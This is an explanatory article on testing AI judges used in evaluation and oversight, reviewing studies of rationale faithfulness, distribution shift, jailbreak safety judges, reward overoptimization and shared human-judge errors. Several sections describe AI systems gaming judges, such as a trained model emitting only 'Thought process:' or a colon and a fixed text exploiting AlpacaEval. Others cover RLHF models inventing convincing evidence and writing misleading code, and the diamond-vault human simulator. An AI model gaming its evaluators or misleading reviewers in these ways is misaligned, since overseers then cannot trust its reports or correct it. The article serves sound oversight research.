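A model's rationale can leave out what decided its verdict. GPT-4o, for example, never mentioned the date labels that had changed its verdicts. Asking for the rationale before the verdict doesn't solve this, because a model may already favour one answer when it starts writing. Many newer models also reason at length before they write anything the user can see. GPT-5.4 used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning on each human rights case, and OpenAI returned at most a short summary of it.

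If a judge gives the same reason as a clinician, it can recognize the problem, but the problem may not have determined its verdict. If it gives a different reason, it may have missed the clinician's concern, given it less weight or lacked the space to mention it. Rationales are more informative when the judge has to list every problem it finds and someone checks whether each one is real.

A researcher can test whether a stated reason affects the verdict by fixing the problem it describes and running the judge again. In the pregnancy example, the researcher would add the warnings about contractions and preeclampsia. If the judge then called the answer complete, those omissions probably affected its verdict. If it still called the answer incomplete and raised new objections, the original reasons were probably not decisive. Adding only the clinician's warning about falling weights would show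 whether that omission affects the judge's verdict at all.

For some uses, whether a judge's rationale caused its verdict hardly matters. A developer who uses the judge's criticisms to revise medical advice needs them to be correct and to cover the most dangerous omissions. The criticisms can be wrong or miss those omissions even when the judge and an expert agree that the advice is "incomplete."

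## Does agreement hold on new material and under training against the judge?

A developer validates a judge on a label set and then uses it on other items. The later answers may come from newer models, users may ask different questions, and violations may be rarer. These are distribution shifts, differences between the material in the label set and the material the judge later scores. Agreement on the label set holds on the new material only if the features the judge responds to still correlate with the right labels.

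### The length judge on a different mix of answers

In the invented set of 100 pairs, the longer answer was better in 80. Suppose the developer later uses the same judges on a model that pads its answers when it is unsure, so the longer answer is better less often. The raters still pick the better answer 95% of the time when it is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter. The quality judge is still right 90% of the time.

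| Pairs where the longer answer is better | Length judge's accuracy | Length judge's agreement with a rater | Quality judge's agreement with a rater | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 67.5% | 72% | 71.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 51% | 63.6% | 59.7% |

The length judge's accuracy falls by 60 points from the first row to the last, but its agreement falls by only 33, because the raters also lean towards longer answers and share some of its mistakes. In the last row the judge is wrong four times out of five, which is much worse than guessing, but a developer who saw its 51% agreement might conclude that it was guessing.

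The quality judge's agreement also falls, by about 17 points, although its accuracy doesn't change. The new pairs are harder for the raters, whose mistakes lower the judge's measured agreement. Falling agreement on new material therefore doesn't by itself show that a judge has failed. The developer also needs to know how often two people agree on the same material.

Which judge agrees more with raters also depends on how often the longer answer is better. If p is the share of pairs in which it is, the length judge agrees with a rater in 0.40 + 0.55p of pairs and the quality judge in 0.58 + 0.28p. The two rates are equal when p is two thirds, and the length judge's is higher above that. A developer who picks the judge with the higher agreement will therefore pick the length judge whenever p is above two thirds in the label set, even if p is far lower in the answers the judge will later score.

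### Old error rates on new outputs

The correction that turns a judge's flag rate into an estimated violation rate is just as fragile. Suppose 5% of a new model's answers are violations. On the label set, the judge had a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.9, but something about the new model's style sets off false alarms, and the true negative rate drops to 0.6. The judge now flags

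0.9 × 5% + 0.4 × 95% = 42.5%

of the answers. The developer, who still believes the old error rates, estimates

(0.425 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.325 / 0.8, or about 41%.

That is eight times the true rate, and the correction has removed less than two points of the error.

The developer can't tell from the flag rate alone that the judge's error rates have changed, because a judge with the old error rates would also flag 42.5% of answers from a model that broke the rule 41% of the time. Human labels on a few dozen flagged answers would show which is happening. In this example, only about one in nine flagged answers is a violation.

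### Safety judges and adversarial prompts

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this kind of failure in safety research. Researchers often test models with adversarial prompts, which try to make a model comply with harmful requests, and use a judge to count how many succeed. But they usually validate the judge on more ordinary outputs.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and collected outputs from four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Four specialized safety judges then classified a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful.

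The judges were right on little more than half of these. HarmBench's own judge was right on as few as 45% of the outputs for one combination of model and prompting method. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. On outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the method.

The paper concludes that judges do barely better than a coin toss in adversarial evaluations, but this depends heavily on how the researchers chose the items. People labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, and they considered just 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless items.) This selection made the test hard, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output in it, and the filter had removed most of the outright refusals that any judge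 would recognize. The same four judges would probably have done far better on a random sample of outputs.

One of the paper's own comparisons suggests that the selection matters more than the adversarial prompts. The researchers also included the same requests without adversarial changes, and for Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting outputs were among the hardest to judge. HarmBench's judge scored 45% on them. If adversarial prompts were the main problem, these outputs should have been easier. To measure the effect of the shift, the researchers would have needed to label random samples of ordinary and adversarial outputs and compare the two.

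Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The raters labelled whether the model was willing to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked, and they counted partial compliance with caveats as harmful. A judge that counted only outputs that are dangerous in practice would reach different verdicts without misreading anything. All four judges were open models, one of them built on Llama 2, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges now available.

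The selection does not undermine the 22% figure, though. A researcher would have counted StrongREJECT's flags as successes, and nearly four out of five in this sample were false alarms. Adding more judges would not fix this. When three of the four judges were all wrong about an output, the fourth was usually wrong too. Three of the judges were right on only 17% to 30% of such outputs, but would have been right on about half if their mistakes had been independent.

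### Judges trained on last year's answers

A milder shift happens whenever developers release a new model. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges trained on older models' answers could still evaluate answers from newer models.

Singh and colleagues used maths problems and multiple-choice questions with known answers, so no human rater's preferences were involved. On the maths problems, the older, weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the newer, stronger ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so recognizing which model wrote an answer couldn't help the judge, though that shortcut works on many label sets. They trained each of three models as a judge in three ways, once on the older models' answers and once on the newer models' answers.

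On the maths problems, all nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, and eight of the nine trained on newer answers did worse on older ones. The judges seem to have learned something specific to the kind of answer they trained on. If the only problem were that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, the judges trained on newer answers should have done better on the older ones.

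Retraining on newer answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points, though the gain was minimal for judges trained only to imitate good example judgments. A gain of 7.6 points is enough to matter when two models are close, but it is much smaller than the length judge's collapse.

Performance held up much better in the other direction. Judges trained on newer answers did nearly as well on older answers as judges trained on those, and with one training method they did better. A developer who updates a judge can therefore usually keep using it on older material. New questions were a bigger problem, and nearly all the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models.

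These judges were small to medium-sized models with special training. A large general-purpose model that follows a written prompt may be less tied to one kind of answer, but developers tune prompts too, often by revising them until the judge agrees with recent human feedback. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested how well tuned prompts perform when the material changes.

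Their judges scored streams of 500 turns from customer-service-style conversations in German and English for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalization, on a scale from 1 to 5. An automatic procedure revised the judge's prompt at intervals, using the human scores so far. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores. The table gives the median error, in points, for Gemma 4 as the judge on streams that began with low scores.

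| How the procedure revised the prompt | Just before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the scoring rubric (large version) | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.59 |
| Rewrote the scoring rubric (small version) | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Added rules and examples | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Only chose examples | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

A developer who chose the prompt that matched people best before the change would have had the worst one immediately after it. That prompt did 11% worse than the original, untuned prompt. The prompt that had matched people least well was the best after the change, and its error barely moved throughout.

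This probably happened because the rewritten rubrics came to reflect that most scores were low, which improves agreement when scores are mostly low but doesn't make the judge better at assessing toxicity. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this kind of specialization plausible but didn't test for it. Each figure is the median of only three runs, and the order of the prompts did not reverse as clearly with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge. The procedure also received accurate human scores immediately, which few developers could arrange. Under those conditions, further revisions recovered much of the lost agreement, though usually not all of it.

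### Judging research proposals

Developers also want to use judges for kinds of work on which nobody has validated them, such as AI safety research. If AI systems are to do much of this research, something has to decide which of their ideas are worth pursuing, and for most proposals there is no known correct answer to check that decision against.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, built at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that an evaluation hadn't covered. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, a judge has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

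Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, little better than chance. To get usable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the remaining labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

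The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. Most others were close to 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general benchmarks. Yet even small models agree with people on around 80% of chat comparisons in MT-Bench.

Even Fable's 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of about five points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. But there is some evidence that Fable did more than guess. With longer reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in the format where it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats.

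Noise in the labels explains only part of the shortfall. If researchers make independent mistakes, 77% agreement between them implies that each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match the labels on about 87% of pairs. By the same calculation, a judge that matches the labels on 60% is right about 64% of the time.

The models' attention to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it explains more of it. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on this, but the models followed the instructions poorly. Fable scored 69% on the 74 pairs where the two proposals came from different questions. Given its overall score, that implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, far worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on the same-question pairs. A judge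 that learned to reward answering the question could agree with people on most chat comparisons, where that is a reasonable criterion, but it was the wrong criterion for these proposals.

Some models did better when given examples of the researchers' preferences, but the models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. This could raise agreement with those ten researchers without making a judge better at recognizing good research.

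How much TASTE reveals about research judgment depends on how good the experts' preferences are. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and Fable may have lacked the time or information to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have measured research judgment by experimental results instead of expert preferences. The two standards could differ, because a model might disagree with experts about which research looks promising and still predict well what will work.

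### When the judge itself causes the shift

New models and new questions change the material for reasons unrelated to the judge, whereas optimization selects outputs for the scores the judge gives them. If the judge makes a certain kind of mistake, outputs that trigger that mistake become more common under optimization.

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is to generate many outputs and keep the one it scores highest. Suppose a model breaks a rule in one answer out of 10,000, and a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.99. On a single answer, the judge is almost always right. But suppose a tester collects 500 answers and reports a success if the judge flags any of them. The chance that at least one answer breaks the rule is about 5%, while the chance that the judge flags at least one is over 99%, assuming its mistakes are independent. The judge's error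 rates are the same as before, but there are now 500 chances for a false flag, and one is enough for the tester to report a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a similar result. One of the methods it covers for testing models makes up to 10,000 attempts and picks the output that a judge rates most harmful. This method appeared to be the most successful on outputs from Gemma 3 1B, but it became the least successful when the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the share of the judge's flags that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

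The same paper followed methods that improve their prompts step by step. The share of outputs that people considered harmful stayed roughly flat as the optimization continued. The judge's scores didn't rise consistently either, so this isn't good evidence that the methods were exploiting the judge.

Training a model on a judge's scores applies the same pressure for much longer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting new human ratings throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a language model against the small ones, and checked the results with the large one.

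At first both scores rose. As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising but the large model's score levelled off and then fell. For the method of choosing the best of n answers, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the large model's score well:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain over an unselected answer, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For the best of n answers, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

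The gain is largest at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Suppose the gain is largest when choosing the best of 10 answers, which gives a distance of about 1.18. The distance doubles at roughly the best of 740, so the answers selected there would be no better than random ones, even though the small model's scores for them would be higher than ever.

Agreement can hold under light optimization, which improved the answers by both measures. Reward models that were larger or had more training data could withstand more optimization. A judge with imperfect agreement can therefore still be useful for training if the developer stops in time, but the developer can't determine when to stop from the small model's own score.

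Errors that a model can learn to trigger are also much more dangerous than random ones. If a judge's mistakes are random, choosing the answers it scores highest still picks better answers on average, just less efficiently. The length judge agreed with raters on 84% of ordinary pairs, but a model trained on its verdicts would learn only to write longer answers, eventually far longer than any in the label set.

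In an extreme case, an answer can win without any substance. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues submitted the same text, designed to exploit the judge, as the answer to every question on AlpacaEval. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, even after the adjustment for length that had made AlpacaEval's rankings match human votes more closely. The adjustment removed the advantage of length, but the judge could still be exploited through another cue.

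Zheng, Pang and colleagues fooled the judge deliberately, but a model can also learn to do so by accident during ordinary training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to solve problems while another language model judged whether each answer matched a reference. The trained model stopped solving the problems and wrote only short openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. Other judges, including GPT-4o, sometimes accepted these openings or even a single colon.

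No person would mark a colon as the right answer to a maths problem, so a label set made of real attempts would contain nothing like it. A judge could agree with people on every item in such a set and still reward the colon. Training exposed the mistake because it kept producing new outputs and reinforcing whatever the judge approved.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a new judge with 20,000 added examples of empty openings marked as wrong, and it almost never accepted such answers. Like the detector ETS built for BABEL essays, this training deals with a trick that someone has already found, but a model trained against the new judge could still find another.

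## What if human raters make the same mistakes as the judge?

Human labels would quickly have exposed the judge that accepted a colon as a correct answer, because people wouldn't make that mistake. But if a confident wrong answer fools both the raters and the judge, their labels match and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

### How a shared mistake raises agreement

Suppose there are two possible verdicts. A rater is right with probability a, the judge is right with probability b, and both are wrong about the same item with probability s. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

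agreement = a + b − 1 + 2s

The table shows three judges compared with a rater who is right 90% of the time.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Items both get wrong | Agreement with the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Independent mistakes | 80% | 2% | 74% |
| Repeats all the rater's mistakes | 80% | 10% | 90% |

The last judge is ten points less accurate than the first but agrees with the rater eight points more often. A single judge can also become less accurate as its agreement with raters rises. In the invented set of 100 pairs, the quality judge is right on about 11 of the 12 pairs that the raters get wrong. If a developer tuned it to copy the raters on those pairs, its agreement would rise from 80.4% to 91.2% while its accuracy fell from 90% to 79.2%.

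Developers calculate agreement, kappa, true positive rates and AUROC from two lists, the judge's outputs and the human labels. Those lists look the same whether every match is correct or a fifth of the matches are shared mistakes, so developers can't distinguish the two cases with any formula that uses only those lists.

Adding raters doesn't help if they make the same mistake. The estimate that MT-Bench voters were right about 89% of the time assumes they made mistakes independently. If two voters who agree on 81% of pairs made the same mistake on 10% of all pairs, each would be right about 80% of the time. In principle, two equally accurate voters who agree on 81% of pairs could each be right anywhere from 9.5% to 90.5% of the time. Finding their actual accuracy requires information from outside the labels, such as the result of running a program or an error that a researcher planted.

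### Confident, long and well-referenced answers

People do rely on surface cues. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully labelled a sample themselves for comparison. The crowd workers tended to miss factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

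Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. Better answers may sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show that a confident tone raised the ratings.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but not necessarily inaccurate, and the instructions told the crowd workers to judge factual errors in absolute terms. The workers still marked these answers as less factual. Yet their chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which the researchers considered good.

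Researchers who knew what they were testing provided the comparison labels, so the labels are an imperfect standard. The models are from 2023, but the finding is about people, who have changed less since then than models have.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, December 2025), a small study, suggests that expertise offers limited protection against these mistakes. Three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to treat the number of references as a sign of credibility, whether or not the references were relevant or even existed. They also rewarded length and rarely objected to irrelevant material. Like the AI judges that mix up fluency and relevance, they confused criteria, for instance by marking an answer down for correctness when their complaint was about depth.

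Some questions were traps. One asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported the problem. The evaluators belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the study.

The study had only three evaluators and 23 prompts, so it is more useful for examples than for measurement. Oliveira and colleagues also didn't compare the same answers with and without references, as a cue test would, so they can't separate the effect of references from that of other differences between the answers.

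If raters generally behave this way, a judge can match them by using the same cues. This may partly explain why surface features alone recovered 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench.

### Training a model to convince people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually through a reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training also makes wrong outputs more convincing, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

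The table shows how evaluators' verdicts changed after training. The last two columns give the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
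| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became hardly any more accurate. On the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

The programming task also produced a real counterpart to the length judge. Wen and colleagues needed a cheap substitute for human evaluators during training. In a pilot, people usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This check had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. A developer who chose the judge that best matched people would therefore have preferred the two-test check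 to a judge that was always right.

These were small models from around 2023, and a later replication casts doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the passages off very early. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, but it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

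Chandna and colleagues retested one of the three set-ups. They restored the missing text and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had fallen slightly while the reward rose.

They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their control run contradicts this. When they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The new model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, where they expected the cut-off inputs to explain less of the effect.

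*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argued that many developers also cut off long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates human raters who don't have time to check it.

The study is still good evidence that people accept well-argued wrong answers, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models produce them. The result for the two-test check is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the question-answering experiments.

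### A judge that predicts the rater

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the theoretical form of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show under each possible plan, and it carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake would look good too. But to predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent that the diamond is gone.

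The developers therefore train an extra part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label, which could produce either of two quite different reporters.

- The direct translator answers from what the model represents about the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

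The translator and the human simulator give identical answers wherever people judge correctly, so their scores differ only where people make mistakes, and there the simulator matches the labels more often. On 1,000 labelled cases with 30 human mistakes, a perfect translator would match 970 labels and a perfect simulator would match all 1,000. If a robber later fools the camera completely, the translator will report the theft, while the simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

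An AI judge could work out whether a proof is valid, or it could predict whether a human rater would call it valid. If both kinds of judge do this accurately, they will agree with raters on every proof the raters assess correctly, but the judge that predicts ratings will have a higher agreement score overall because it also matches the raters' mistakes.

An obvious answer is to get better labels by installing more cameras or giving raters more time and better tools. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat the new sensors too.

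They looked instead for training methods that would produce the translator even when the two fit the labels equally well. The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, offered prizes for such methods and received 197 proposals. The table lists four of the main ideas from its *ELK prize results*, with the center's objection to each.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
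|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the facts | The simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same | The reporter can vary its answers at random |
| Reward answers that help another AI do a task | True answers contain useful information | The reporter can hide information in its wording, or in answers nobody can check |
| Penalize sudden changes of answer | If a robber blocks the camera faster each time, the simulator's answer flips once the move is too quick to see | A small change inside the model can stand for a large change in the world, like adding "not" to a sentence |
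| Penalize using many parts of the model | A few internal values may be enough to settle the question | It may take even fewer to predict what a person will believe |

The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. These objections don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator.

Probes are a more practical way to try to find out what a model represents, but their results have been mixed. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes did much better on misleading pairs of answers, but those probes were trained on human labels. A probe trained that way may also detect the model's prediction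 of what a rater would say.

### When several judges agree

A developer who doubts the human labels might check them against other AI judges, but this helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when different companies built them. Some of this may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models will tend to choose the same correct option, and the researchers will count that as a shared mistake.

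Kim and colleagues then used each company's most accurate model to mark the others. These judges scored weaker models too high, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. They also scored stronger models too low.

Shared mistakes limit how much voting can improve accuracy. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

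Judges of a different design don't necessarily make different mistakes either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three ordinary AI judges with two decision models, which are faster and return probabilities without writing text. They took the 84 most confident errors that one decision model, Jev, made across seven datasets. The ordinary judges gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if their mistakes were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

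However, an "error" here means a departure from the human label, and the raters often disagreed with each other. Several raters had labelled 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they were split on 62 of those. When four models give the same answer and the raters are divided, the label may be wrong. That explanation is less plausible where the raters were unanimous, as they were for some of the repeated errors.

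*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among judges with agreement among people. Five judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people. The last column estimates how closely the judges' shared opinion matches the people's once individual noise is removed. It is the judge-person correlation divided by the square root of the product of the other two.

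| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Shared opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The judges came close to matching people as well as people match one another only on task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify. On the other two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as often as people did, but what they agreed on was partly different from what people agreed on. A developer who saw only the first column could not tell this.

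Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that adding judges doesn't solve the problem, although it does help in their results. On linguistic acceptability, a single judge had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two human raters. Averaging all five judges raised this to 0.38, close to the 0.43 for a third human rater. But they estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would reach only about 0.40. If we apply the same reasoning to people, an unlimited number of human raters would reach about 0.73. Averaging more judges reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove the differences from people that the judges share.

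The study treats the human ratings as the standard, so it can't show whether the judges or the human raters were mistaken when they disagreed. This matters most for hallucinations (invented or unsupported claims), because whether a claim is invented is a matter of fact, and Hosking and colleagues' raters often missed factual errors. Some of the gap could come from errors that the judges caught and the people missed, or from errors that only the people recognized because they knew the languages and local circumstances. Someone would have to check the claims to find out.

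### When preference is the standard

Some criteria may depend only on what the raters prefer, so the raters can't be wrong about them. If a developer's only aim is to please readers who prefer longer bedtime stories, then longer stories are better for that developer, and a judge that shares the readers' preference isn't biased. In the formula, the rater's accuracy a is 1 by definition and s is 0, so agreement equals the judge's accuracy.

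This defence works for questions that are purely matters of taste, but most questions people ask a chatbot are not. Someone who prefers the more confident of two medical answers presumably also wants it to be true. Hosking and colleagues make this distinction when they write that a "*pleasing* response is not necessarily a *useful* one".

People's preferences can also change when they learn more. A rater may choose a long answer because it looks thorough, then change their mind on noticing that half of it repeats the other half. The first choice was then a mistake by the rater's own standards. A reader who enjoys long stories, however, will still enjoy them after seeing the word count. Developers can therefore test whether a preference is a matter of taste by pointing out the padding or giving raters time to check the facts, then asking them to choose again. Some MT-Bench voters, for example,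 were willing to change their vote after reading GPT-4's reasons.

Even if readers really do prefer longer stories, the length judge isn't necessarily a good judge of stories. Readers who prefer 600 words to 300 may hate a story of 6,000 words, but the length judge would rank it first.

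## How should a judge used in oversight be tested?

A judge that always picks the longer answer would pass most of the tests developers run today. It can agree well with raters, it repeats its verdicts, and it gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first. To expose it, a developer needs labels that length doesn't predict, or edits that change an answer's length without changing its substance. Other failures need other tests, so a good validation procedure combines several.

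### What existing protocols cover

The closest thing to official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance recommends comparing a judge's outputs with human judgements on a representative sample, checking the judge for bias, considering several judges or rubrics, and having people review results periodically. It also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. The guidance builds on a draft by the US standards agency NIST, which asked for public comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026.

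The Network's guidance is mainly about measuring what models can do. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, though much of AI oversight relies on judges for those tests. It also doesn't include testing the judge with edits that should change its verdict, so a judge that misses small but important errors could pass.

Norman and colleagues propose a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol with five steps. Developers report kappa alongside raw agreement, run each pair in both orders, and repeat the test at least three times. They use at least two benchmarks, one labelled by preference and one by correctness. They also check that a highly repeatable judge doesn't favour one position. The length judge could pass every step except the two-benchmark step, which it would fail if length didn't predict the correct answers.

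The protocol's check on answer order can also miss errors, because it uses the overall share of wins for the first position. If a judge wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, the errors cancel out. GPT-4o mini's position bias on MT-Bench was only 0.047, below the protocol's limit of 0.10, but swapping the answers changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench. Developers should also report the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped.

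Chen and colleagues list six checks, most of them about the label set. They ask developers to state how they obtained each label, report how well a surface-only predictor does, compare it with a human ceiling, and retrain it on shuffled labels. They also ask for edits in both directions, and for a public record of where each item came from so that others can repeat the checks. Their list doesn't cover a judge's reasons or what happens once the judge is in use.

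### A procedure in six steps

Combining these protocols with the experiments on reasons and new material gives the following procedure.

1. State what the judge should measure and how developers will use its verdicts. The International Network advises evaluators to define the construct precisely, list what it excludes and measure its parts separately. This catches rubrics that omit something important, such as the dose in a medical answer. It is also the time to ask whether a program could do the checking instead, and whether a missed violation is worse than a false alarm.

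2. Collect labels from people who don't know where each item came from. This prevents labels from merely recording which model or prompt produced an answer. Chen and colleagues showed annotators each pair of sentences in random order, mixed control edits with substance edits, and required a quotation of the words that went too far. Annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdicts either. Because people can share a judge's mistakes, some items need labels that don't depend on raters.

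3. Report kappa beside a human ceiling and a surface-only baseline, all on the same items. This catches label sets that a judge could match without assessing the substance. If the confidence intervals of the ceiling and the baseline overlap, high agreement reveals little, and the developer needs a better label set. Reruns, swapped orders and separate true positive and true negative rates also belong here.

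4. Edit items in both directions. Control edits catch a judge that relies on surface cues, and substance edits catch one that overlooks real differences. People have to confirm that each edit does what its writer intended.

5. Compare reasons on a sample. This catches correct verdicts that rest on irrelevant points. Two experts should list their reasons independently, which would supply the human baseline that DeLucia and colleagues' study of medical advice lacked.

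6. Keep checking verdicts by hand after the judge goes into use. This catches changes in the material and in the judge itself, since companies sometimes update the models they host without saying so. The International Network recommends keeping the judge's logs and recording the model version and provider.

When comparing reasons, developers should also count the items the judge got wrong. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave a relevant reason for 75% of its correct verdicts on a hard set of pairs. But it was right so rarely that only about 20% of all items got both a correct verdict and a relevant reason, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are based on a handful of rationales per judge, so they are more useful for illustrating the calculation than for ranking the models.

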